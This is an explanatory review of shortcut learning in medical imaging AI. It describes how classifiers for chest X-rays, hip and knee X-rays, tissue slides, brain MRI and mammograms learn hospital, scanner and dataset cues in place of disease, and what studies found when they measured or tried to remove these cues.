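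They then trained on the Spanish images, expecting a fairer result because both classes came from one region and one research team had published them. The networks again did well on images from their training sources and poorly on images from elsewhere. The negative images, from a dataset called PadChest, came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several, and the two collections covered different years.

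The team considered other explanations for the poor external results. Simpler networks did no better. The laboratory-confirmed positives from Spain might have shown no visible disease, so the researchers also counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

To see what the networks relied on, the researchers swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by almost 300 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These figures come from individual images, so they show that such cues can overwhelm a prediction, but not how often this happens.

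Some shortcuts may also work at a new hospital. The team found that networks could still identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from other hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both the training and external data, a network that uses it will seem reliable in an external test.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, first cropped every image to the lungs, which removed most of the markers and text. A network trained on German COVID-19 cases and NIH pneumonia cases had an AUC of 1.00 on held-back images from those sources but 0.38 on images from others. Since 0.38 is below chance, the cues it had learned tended to indicate the wrong class in the new images. When both classes came from the Valencia region, the AUC was 0.96 on the training sources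 and 0.63 on new ones, so using more similar sources reduced the shortcut but did not remove it.

These results should have raised suspicion, because radiologists find COVID-19 hard to diagnose from an X-ray alone. Ben Ahmed and colleagues tabulated 15 earlier results, only one of which came from a test on a source not used in training. Several earlier studies had compared adults with COVID-19 to children aged one to five with pneumonia, so a network could tell the two groups apart by rib cage size.

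When both classes are collected at one site, the AUC is more modest but varies less between hospitals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a network trained on 17,537 X-rays from a single site, with 3,264 positive and 4,802 negative patients. Its AUC was 0.82 on later images from that site, 0.81 and 0.82 at two other sites, and 0.79 on a collection from many institutions. This is not a controlled comparison with the earlier networks, since the patients and training methods also differed. But one would expect a network that relies mainly on the disease to have a similar AUC at each hospital.

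The faulty networks probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021) that clinical use was likely rare or nonexistent, because doctors diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one network had reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone used it on patients.

### When a second hospital makes a classifier worse

The COVID-19 datasets tied the source perfectly to the label. Ordinary pooling creates a weaker link, and researchers often assume that the benefit of extra images outweighs it. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this assumption on four public datasets, each from a different hospital. Prevalence varied widely between them:

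| | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) | ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | PadChest (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |
| Pneumonia | 6.82% | 2.43% | 1.31% | 4.84% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 17.05% | 12.38% | 2.51% | 9.15% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 11.83% | 26.01% | 2.11% | 1.23% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 4.19% | 9.25% | 4.66% | 0.31% |

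The nine labels were seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding". For each label, the researchers trained one network on data from one hospital and another on data from that hospital plus a second. With four choices for the first hospital, three for the second and nine labels, this gave 108 comparisons. The researchers repeated the training three times for each set-up.

They tested both networks on images from the two hospitals together. This favours the network with the larger training set, because its added images come from one of the test hospitals. They then split the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four. A pooled AUC can rise while a classifier fails on one of these groups, as the Mount Sinai results suggest, but the worst-group accuracy would then be low.

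Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). Part of the benefit in the others came from having more images. When the researchers cut the two-hospital set to the size of the one-hospital set, the share of comparisons with lower worst-group accuracy rose to 51%.

### The shortcut group and the leftover group

A drop in accuracy could have many causes, so Compton and colleagues looked at which patients it affected. Suppose a network trains on Boston and NIH images to detect pneumonia, which is about five times as common in the Boston images. The crudest shortcut would be to answer "pneumonia" for every Boston image and "no pneumonia" for every NIH image. It would be right about Boston patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, whom the researchers call the shortcut group. It would be wrong about the leftover group, which is Boston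 patients without pneumonia and NIH patients with it.

A network that learns more about pneumonia should not lose accuracy in any group, but one that learns to recognize the hospital should gain accuracy in the shortcut group and lose it in the leftover group. That gain and loss occurred in 37 of the 47 comparisons that got worse. The lowest-scoring group was part of the leftover group in 44 of those 47 comparisons, and in 92 of all 108. This pattern differs from that of a network that had only become less likely to report disease, which would have lost accuracy on diseased patients and gained it on healthy ones at both hospitals.

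The explanation does not fit the remaining ten cases, though differences in labelling between the datasets may account for some of them. Shortcut learning could also have occurred in comparisons where performance improved. If the first hospital had few patients with the disease, the extra examples could have helped more than the shortcut hurt.

The damage was usually greatest when the added hospital had a much lower prevalence than the first. A simple statistical model used only the disease and the ratio of the two prevalences, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes in worst-group accuracy.

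### How little of an image identifies the hospital

Compton and colleagues found that networks trained to detect disease also encoded which hospital an image came from. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the hospital from each network's internal features. Images with and without the disease had separate probes, so the probes could not use differences in prevalence to identify the hospital. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, even for hospitals absent from the network's training data. The same features predicted the disease with only 70–80% accuracy.

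The researchers also trained networks directly to identify which of the four hospitals an image came from, using a square cropped from its centre. Accuracy was 99.9% with the full 224×224 pixels, 90.4% with a 32×32 crop and 73.0% with an 8×8 crop, compared with 25% by chance. Distinguishing the Boston and Stanford images from the NIH and Spanish ones was easier, with 99.6% accuracy from the 8×8 crop.

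Such a crop contains about 0.1% of the picture, too little to show a marker or the patient's position, so the difference must lie in properties such as brightness, contrast and grain. Cropping an X-ray to the lungs would not change these, which may be why it did not help the COVID-19 networks.

### Why pneumonia suffered more than an enlarged heart

Prevalence alone does not explain which diagnoses got worse. Cardiomegaly is about seven times as common in the Boston images as in the NIH ones, an even wider gap than for pneumonia. Yet adding data from a second hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, while for pneumonia it rarely improved accuracy and often reduced it by a large amount.

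The median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects how hard each condition is to diagnose. An enlarged heart is a large, distinct shape, whereas pneumonia can look like several other conditions. If an image contains little evidence about the disease, its likelihood ratio stays close to 1 and the prediction depends largely on the hospital's prevalence. Knowing the hospital helps less when the network can clearly detect the disease.

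This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The datasets used different programs to read the reports, and radiologists often report pneumonia as a suspicion, so its labels may also have differed more between hospitals. If the explanation holds for skin lesions, site should matter most for early melanomas without the usual signs.

### Balancing the two hospitals

If unequal prevalence creates the shortcut, equalising it should help. Compton and colleagues removed images without the disease from the hospital with the lower prevalence until both hospitals had the same prevalence. In 45 of the 47 comparisons that had got worse, balancing gave higher worst-group accuracy than pooling without balancing. But in 14 of the 47, training on the first hospital alone was still better than training on the balanced set.

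Balancing discards a lot of data. Judging by the prevalences, balancing pneumonia across the Boston and NIH images would remove about four fifths of the NIH images. This loss probably explains why balancing lowered the worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 comparisons in which plain pooling had helped. Overall, 27% of the balanced sets did worse than a single hospital's data, compared with 43% of the unbalanced ones. When the researchers held the number of images constant, the share of balanced sets that did worse fell to 16%.

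Balancing helped most when disease prevalence differed widely between the hospitals, whichever hospital had the higher prevalence. It failed most often for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and the researchers offer a theoretical reason. Equal prevalence removes the link between hospital and disease across the whole dataset, but a link can remain among images that look alike. For example, if a faint shadow usually means disease at one hospital but is often a processing effect at the other, the diseased images with that shadow will come mostly from the first hospital. In theory, this can happen when an image does not fully reveal its hospital. The atelectasis networks fit that condition, since probes identified the hospital from their features with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for the other networks.

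Compton and colleagues list several limits of their study. They predicted one label at a time, though most chest X-ray networks learn many at once. They used one type of network and chose when to stop training by a score that ignored the hospital, so other choices might have produced better results from two hospitals' data. They balanced the data only by removing images and did not try reweighting, which keeps all of them. They studied only pairs of chest X-ray datasets, and they give no general rule for when to pool.

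A drawback of worst-group accuracy is that it depends on the score threshold at which a network reports disease. Setting a different threshold for each hospital might eliminate some of the losses without retraining, but this requires knowing which hospital each X-ray came from and would not help at a new hospital.

### Hip fractures in one health system

Matching patients is another way to measure how much a network depends on the circumstances in which an X-ray was taken. Badgeley and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, taken on 12 devices in emergency, inpatient and outpatient care. About 3% showed a fracture. They also recorded five facts about the patient, such as age and recent falls, and 14 about the hospital's handling of the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority.

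Networks could predict all 20 variables from the image better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.78 for fracture. The scanner result is sometimes misreported. *SHORTKIT-ML*, for example, describes it as scanner identity predicting fracture labels perfectly, but the network predicted the scanner model perfectly from the image.

The hospital's records predicted fractures better than the images did. A model that used only the records had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. This makes sense if doctors who suspect a fracture send the patient to a particular department and ask for an urgent scan, because the records then contain much of the doctor's judgement.

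To test whether the image network was using the same information, the researchers left it unchanged and altered the test set. They kept the 207 test images with fractures and chose about as many without, matching them to the fracture cases more and more closely:

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
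| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the network did no better than chance. Matching only on age and sex, the usual precaution, had revealed almost none of the confounding. Closer matching makes the task harder because the remaining patients without fractures resemble those with fractures in many ways, but a network that could detect fractures should still have scored well above 0.5.

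The network's design made this outcome likely. The researchers shrank each image to 299×299 pixels, extracted features with a network trained on everyday photographs, without retraining its layers on hip X-rays, and kept only the ten combinations of features that varied most between images. The scanner was the strongest influence on eight of those ten. A thin fracture line could easily be lost in this process, and only 572 training images showed a fracture.

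Badgeley and colleagues applied the same kind of test to predictions from a second network, which Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, Australia, had trained on twice as many images, 12% of them with fractures and all from emergency departments. This network first located the hip joint and then examined that area at 1024×1024 pixels. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on this time, so some confounding could have gone undetected, but the result shows that a good fracture detector need not depend on the variables they did match. It also agrees with the pattern in chest X-rays, where the hospital mattered less when the network could detect the disease.

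### Beer and refried beans in knee X-rays

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to make an absurd prediction. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, they used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

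A knee X-ray doesn't show what the patient eats, but diets can differ between clinics, and clinics use different machines, so a network may be able to predict diet from traces of the machine. The team removed cues such as the machine's manufacturer and the site, but the networks still found other patterns. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had not used before.

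Part of the result may come from sex differences. Men drink more beer than women on average and have larger knees, so a network that estimated sex from the bones could predict beer drinking better than chance without using any information about the clinic. That would still be a shortcut, but it would work at any hospital. The researchers also caution that a network may not use such cues in other tasks. The experiment is most useful as a warning that, in a dataset from several clinics, an AUC of 0.63 or even 0.73 is weak evidence that an image contains any information about a disease.

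### Chest X-ray models in 2025 and 2026

Newer and larger networks have not solved the problem of moving between hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of the four public datasets separately and tested them on all four. They also found that a network could name the dataset almost perfectly. The network type with the best internal results on three of the datasets had these AUCs, averaged over six labels:

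| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| CheXpert | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.652 | 0.516 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.578 | 0.646 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

The network trained on the Boston images did no better than chance on images from anywhere else. Like the network trained only on Barcelona's skin images, it saw images from just one hospital, so it could not have learned a shortcut based on differences between hospitals. The failure must come from differences in machines, patients and labelling programs, perhaps along with shortcuts between departments in Boston. Random variation in training may also have played a large part. The seven network types trained in Boston scored from 0.485 to 0.860 on the Spanish images, and the researchers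 trained each only once.

Large models pretrained on X-rays and reports are the current alternative to training from scratch. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one such model, MedCLIP, which was pretrained on several chest X-ray collections, including the Boston and Stanford ones. They froze its image network, attached 17 probes at successive depths and trained the probes to detect disease in ChestX-ray14 and PadChest.

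Chest drains are tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A drain shows that someone has already made the diagnosis, so a network that detects drains instead of the pneumothorax itself will miss the untreated patients who need help. An earlier network had an AUC of 0.94 on ChestX-ray14 images with drains and 0.77 on those without. For MedCLIP's final probe, the figures were 0.840 and 0.812. The smaller gap is encouraging, but the drain labels are unreliable. Of five inspected images without a pneumothorax that were labelled as having no drain, three showed a drain.

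PadChest allows a cleaner comparison, because its images come from one hospital with two makes of scanner. Cardiomegaly was about equally common on both, while pneumothorax was some twenty times as common in the test images from the Philips machines:

| Diagnosis | Prevalence, Imaging Dynamics | Prevalence, Philips | AUC, Imaging Dynamics | AUC, Philips | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
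| Cardiomegaly | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.917 | 0.893 | 0.905 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.04% | 0.7% | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.875 |

For pneumothorax, the AUC on all images is higher than the AUC for either scanner, as in the pooled pneumonia test at NIH and Mount Sinai, while for cardiomegaly it lies between the two. Predicting from the scanner alone would give an AUC of about 0.73 for pneumothorax and 0.51 for cardiomegaly. The probes therefore probably gained from recognising the scanner, even though the underlying network was frozen and had not trained on PadChest.

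The evidence is thin, since the test set held only 82 pneumothorax cases, four of them from the Imaging Dynamics machines. Pedersen and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the scanner had its effect. Noise spread across a whole image should influence the early layers, while a distinct object such as a drain should influence the later ones. The pneumothorax probes on PadChest became more confident in the early layers, as expected if the network were detecting scanner noise. But the Imaging Dynamics images also carry a letter "R" in one corner, and the team concluded that they could not tell from the curves whether the network had picked up the noise or the letter.

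## Tissue slides, brain scans and the foundation models trained on them

On a tissue slide, traces of the hospital appear in the colour and texture of the tissue. The same pixels show the disease, so the traces can't be cropped out like a letter in the corner of an image.

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining a thin slice of tumour under a microscope, and laboratories differ in how they prepare it. Technicians either freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax, and each method leaves different artefacts. They then stain the slice with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. The shades depend on the recipe and on how long the slice stays in each stain. A scanner then turns the slide into an image file, and scanners differ in calibration, magnification and compression.

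### Recognising the hospital from a stained slide

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive of tumour slides and genetic data from many hospitals. It holds over 20,000 digital slides, and much of the research on predicting mutations or survival from slides depends on it. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) examined slides from more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer.

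For breast cancer, every patient characteristic that the researchers compared varied significantly between the contributing hospitals, including age, ancestry, hormone receptors and the share of patients whose disease progressed within three years. The disease progressed in most patients at only two hospitals. A network that could identify those two hospitals could therefore predict a poor outcome without using any features of the tumour.

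Neural networks can easily tell which hospital a tissue slide came from. Howard and colleagues trained networks to do this and measured how well they separated each hospital's slides from all the others. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the result.

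Researchers often try to remove staining differences with stain normalisation, which shifts each slide's colours towards a common standard. This lowered the AUC for identifying a slide's hospital only modestly, and the average AUC stayed at 0.85 or above for every method and cancer. Normalisation made the average colours more alike but barely changed the texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies. Forcing the texture to match would be risky, because texture also carries information about the tumour.

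To compare the effects of staining and biology, the researchers trained networks on slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, to pick out 23 of 69 patients. In some runs, the 23 differed from the rest in their tumours' oestrogen receptors, a biological difference that is visible on slides. In others, the researchers added an artificial staining fault to the 23 patients' slides. Once many of the slides had the fault, the biological difference had little effect. When all 23 had the fault, the AUC was 1.00, and at least 0.934 after normalisation. These figures are similar to those for real hospitals, which suggests that networks recognise a hospital more by how it prepares slides than by its patients. The similarity is only suggestive, though, because the researchers chose the strength of the fault.

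### A split that keeps each hospital on one side

Researchers commonly evaluate networks trained on TCGA with cross-validation. They divide the patients into three groups, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each group has served as the test set. If they divide the patients at random, nearly every hospital appears in both the training and test sets.

Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all the patients from one hospital in the same group. Because hospitals differ in their patients, allocating hospitals at random could put most of the patients with a given mutation in one group. The researchers therefore used quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method, to make the proportions in the three groups as equal as possible. The balance was as good as in an ordinary split for 32 of the 58 characteristics they studied. It was off by more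 than ten patients for seven characteristics, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

They then trained networks to predict each characteristic under both kinds of split. Some of the largest changes were:

| Characteristic | Cancer | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry | Lung, squamous cell | 0.789 | 0.504 |
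| Ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* gene fusion | Lung, adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Progression within three years | Lung, squamous cell | 0.589 | 0.485 |

When the hospitals were kept apart, AUC fell by an average of 0.069 across all 58 characteristics. Of the 56 that the networks could predict under the ordinary split, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer detectable. Stain normalisation reduced the share that became undetectable from 36% to between 18% and 27%.

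As with the skin classifiers, unfamiliar images alone could lower the scores. But unfamiliarity should affect all predictions, and scores for characteristics with a clear basis in the tissue changed little. They did not change for tumour grade in head and neck cancer or for the status of HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment. Most of the mutations that the group had predicted in earlier work also remained detectable. The results below 0.5 may come from cues whose link to a mutation was reversed at new hospitals, or from chance, since some of the mutations were rare.

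The results for ancestry have the most worrying implications. In breast cancer, a network could infer ancestry only when it had been trained on other slides from the same hospital, presumably because hospitals serve different populations. The University of Chicago was the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with the ordinary split wrongly assigned African ancestry to its European patients more often than networks trained with the hospitals kept apart. That comparison included 20 patients, only three of them European. Still, women of African ancestry with breast cancer have a worse prognosis, partly because of delayed or less intensive treatment. A network trained to predict survival could therefore learn to predict worse outcomes for patients from certain hospitals, reproducing an inequality in care.

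Keeping hospitals apart in the split also hides a real biological association if it exists at only one hospital. Howard and colleagues recommend the method for deciding which findings are worth testing on outside data, not as a replacement for that testing.

### A network that learned hospitals while learning cancers

Howard's networks were trained specifically to identify hospitals. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network picks up the same information while learning a different task. They compared two networks with the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 sites. DenseNet had been trained only on everyday photographs, while KimiaNet had been trained further on TCGA slides to distinguish cancer types. The researchers left both networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on their features to identify the site.

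For the 24 sites that contributed the most slides, the classifier was right 70% of the time with DenseNet's features and 86% with KimiaNet's. For the smaller sites, the figures were 53% and 75%. Features from a network never trained on tissue are therefore enough to identify many hospitals, and training on cancer classification makes the hospitals easier to identify.

Part of the reason may be that the site helps to identify the cancer. Of the 141 sites, 57 appeared to have contributed only one type of cancer, so recognising one of those sites is enough to identify the type. To check whether KimiaNet encodes more about hospitals only because it encodes cancer types better, the researchers repeated the test within each cancer type. Its features were still better at revealing the site, by 14 percentage points on average. That gap may have other causes, because a network trained on tissue may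 preserve more detail of every kind, and KimiaNet had probably trained on many of the slides used in the test.

The effect was easier to see in image search, which pathologists can use to find past cases that resemble a new one. The researchers took ten prostate cancer slides from the University of Pittsburgh and searched for the five closest matches to each among 40 slides of the same cancer. Pittsburgh supplied a quarter of the 40 slides, so about 12 of the 50 matches would come from there by chance, but 43 did. The hospital therefore affected the system's output, which the site classifier alone could not show.

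### Parkinson's scans from 41 sites

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners differ in manufacturer, field strength and settings, and magnetic field irregularities can distort the shape of the brain in a scan. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, pooled 1,880 scans from 41 sites, 46% of them from people with Parkinson's disease. They removed the skull from each scan and aligned the brain to a standard template. Then they trained networks to name the site from three versions of the data:

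| Version of the scan | Accuracy in naming the site |
|---|---|
| Aligned scan | 85% |
| Aligned scan, with brightness matched to the template | 85% |
| Map of how far each part of the brain had to stretch or shrink to fit the template | 54% |

Matching the brightness did not change the accuracy. The maps contain no brightness values, yet the network still named the right site from them for more than half of the scans. It may have used scanner distortions, alignment errors, or real differences between the people scanned. When the researchers assigned the scans at random to ten invented sites, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected by chance.

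Differences in recruitment could make this a shortcut for diagnosis. One of the contributing studies mainly enrolled people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease, while another sought patients at all stages, and sites often used their own scanners and settings. The scanner can then help predict who is likely to be ill and how advanced the illness is. Disease status and scanner type both contributed significantly to the networks' success in identifying the site. The network also identified the site correctly for 93% of healthy participants but only 75% of patients. Souza and colleagues note that they did not show that a Parkinson's classifier uses any of this information.

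Scanning the same people at several sites is the cleanest way to separate the effects of equipment from those of recruitment. According to *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026), a team led by Yamashita did this and found that equipment and recruitment each produced differences about as large as those associated with the psychiatric disorders under study.

### Two traps in reading a probe

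Instead of training a network for each task, many groups now freeze a foundation model and train a probe on its features, as Pedersen and colleagues did with MedCLIP. If the probe predicts the hospital well, it does not follow that the model learned to distinguish hospitals during pretraining, or that its diagnoses depend on the hospital.

Rahbar tested whether probes could identify the acquisition site from the features of two frozen brain MRI models, one pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans and the other on CT scans. The test scans came from 546 people at six sites in a collection assembled for autism research. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes on the final stage of the two models scored 0.948 and 0.926 for site. The best score for sex, age or diagnosis at any stage was 0.41.

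In control tests, an untrained copy of the model with random weights scored 0.956. The raw image, shrunk to 12×12×12 blocks and used without any model, scored 0.95. Each block spans about 14 mm of the head, so the signal must be something coarse, such as overall brightness or the position of the head in the frame. Random layers scramble an image but keep such properties. Adjusting the features for age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the site score. The findings also held for two other types of untrained network and for different sites in a second collection.

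Without these controls, a reader would credit pretraining with a signal that was already in the scans. Rahbar recommends reporting both controls with every probe, and a probe for the source of skin images would need them too. Repeated splits of the data also matter. On one random split, pretraining seemed to clearly help in five of 30 comparisons on sex, age and diagnosis, but over 50 splits the number fell to one. However, all the models predicted these properties weakly, so the test might have missed a modest benefit.

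*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports that a frozen mammography model separated datasets almost perfectly even after identical preprocessing, and treats the signal as part of the pretrained features. But an untrained copy of the model might have separated them as well, so the signal may not come from pretraining.

The second trap is that a model may contain information that its predictions do not use. Balanced photoacoustic images, for example, still revealed the device but did not skew the diagnosis. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes a related experiment with two datasets, WUSTL and OPTIMAM. A network trained to identify the dataset reached an AUC of 0.954. Features from a separate network trained to detect cancer also revealed the dataset, with an AUC of 0.872. When the researchers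 sampled cancers and non-cancers equally from both datasets, the AUC for identifying the dataset from these features fell to 0.692, and the cancer AUC on the combined datasets moved closer to the AUC on each alone. The images were as recognisable as before, but information about the dataset was less useful to the network for predicting cancer.

### PathoROB and the robustness index

Pathology has the most systematic measurements of this kind. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models and introduced the robustness index. A model turns each tissue image into a list of numbers, so images can be nearer to or further from one another. For a given image, researchers find its nearest neighbours, 25 of them in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin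 cancer subtyping* (2025), and calculate:

robustness index = neighbours with the same tissue type / neighbours from the same hospital

If 15 neighbours show the same type of tissue and 20 come from the same hospital, the index is 15/20, or 0.75, and the hospital affects which images are neighbours more than the biology does. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, and that probes on nine of the ten identified the hospital with 93–99% accuracy.

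De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of classifiers built on these features. When a classifier mistook one cancer for another, the wrong label tended to match the labels of other images from the same hospital, which is hard to explain unless the hospital was influencing the predictions.

PathoROB, a benchmark by Jonah Kömen and others, extends the work to 20 foundation models. *Nature Communications* published it in June 2026, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes it as covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its image sets are balanced so that differences in case mix between hospitals do not distort the comparison. On its version of the index, where 1 means full robustness, the 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877.

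*Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, from analytica-world, describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital whose other samples were almost all healthy. The low melanoma scores that Bayes' rule predicts for MoleMax images arise in the same way.

The index is limited because it measures which images lie close together, and a trained classifier can ignore much of that arrangement. A classifier built on a model with a modest score could still be sound if the training data were balanced, and a good score doesn't guarantee a sound classifier when one hospital supplies nearly all the cancers.

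### Seventeen brain MRI datasets

If features that reveal the site are not necessarily harmful, something else may explain why frozen models fail on new data. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, looked for the cause in 4,167 scans from 17 public brain MRI datasets. The datasets shared few disease labels, so the researchers chose a simpler task, in which probes had to identify which of four MRI sequences had produced each scan. A sequence is a scanner setting that determines which tissues and fluids appear bright.

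The researchers trained probes on 16 datasets and tested them on the one left out. Chance was 0.06 for naming the dataset and 0.25 for the sequence:

| Source of the features | Naming the dataset | Naming the sequence, same dataset | Naming the sequence, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple image statistics | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| BrainIAC, pretrained on brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
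| BrainFM, pretrained on brain MRI | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| SAM-Med3D, pretrained on CT and MRI | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 3DINO, pretrained on MRI, CT and PET | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 3DINO's design with random weights | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

A probe could identify the source dataset most easily from 3DINO's features, and 3DINO was also the best at recognising sequences in a new dataset. The same architecture with random weights made the source hardest to identify and did poorly on new data. How easily a probe can identify the source is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will work on other datasets.

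Luu and Tuchinov give a geometric explanation. A simple probe separates two classes by drawing a boundary across the space of features. If two types of scan differ from left to right in that space in one dataset and from top to bottom in another, each dataset is easy to sort alone, but the boundary drawn for the first is useless for the second. They measured how well the directions in a new dataset agreed with those in the training datasets, and transfer tended to be better when agreement was greater (a rank correlation of 0.60). Moving each dataset's average to the same point did not significantly improve the results, so the datasets had not simply shifted as a whole.

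This also explains why deleting the source can fail. The researchers applied four standard removal methods to eight sets of features, and none of the 32 combinations significantly improved sequence recognition in new datasets. One method made it almost impossible to identify the dataset from most of the networks' features, but it also lowered the accuracy of naming the sequence by 0.14 to 0.24 within the training datasets. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by at most 0.05. Rahbar had found a similar entanglement when using a frozen model to outline brain structures. Removing site information from every stage of the model reduced the overlap with the reference outlines from 0.84 to 0.18.

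The sequence affects the whole scan and is much easier to recognise than most diseases. When Luu and Tuchinov repeated the test with the patient's sex, a subtler property, every model scored between 0.51 and 0.69 on unseen datasets, where chance is 0.50.

### Mammography models on ten datasets

Mammograms allow a test on an actual diagnosis. Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, froze five foundation models and trained simple classifiers on their features. They used ten datasets from several continents, seven of which recorded whether the breast was healthy or had a benign or malignant growth. The table gives the average F1 score for that diagnosis:

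| Frozen model | Pretraining images | Trained and tested on one dataset | Tested on other datasets | Trained on the pooled datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MammoCLIP | Mammograms | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| GLORIA | X-rays | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday images | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| CLIP | Everyday images | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| MedCLIP | X-rays | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Classifiers trained on one dataset lost about half their score or more on the others. MammoCLIP scored best within a dataset but did no better than DINOv2 on new ones. Its features clustered tightly by dataset, while those of MedCLIP, the weakest model, did not. As in the brain study, the absence of a visible site signal did not indicate a good model.

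Pooling raised the scores but also reintroduced the confound. The Lebanese dataset had 1,993 benign scans and two malignant ones, and the Iraqi dataset had 125 malignant scans and no benign ones. Based on the published counts, a baseline that knew only which dataset each scan came from would separate malignant from benign scans with an AUC of 0.72. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the classifiers learning each dataset's mix of diagnoses, and the experiment does not show how much. The pooled classifiers' scores also varied between test datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for MammoCLIP.

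Germani and colleagues returned to the question in *When multi-institutional dataset aggregation masks shortcut-like behavior* (2026). According to Luu and Tuchinov's summary, classifiers trained on the pooled data failed differently from one dataset to another, in both their error rates and the reliability of their stated confidence.

### Does larger, more varied pretraining help?

Pathology models trained on more data tend to be more robust to differences between hospitals. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness across the 20 PathoROB models. The larger collections probably also came from more hospitals, and the newer models used better training methods, so the figure does not isolate the effect of size. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) suggests that the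 variety of training data matters more than its volume, but it assessed performance on diagnostic and similar tasks, not dependence on the hospital.

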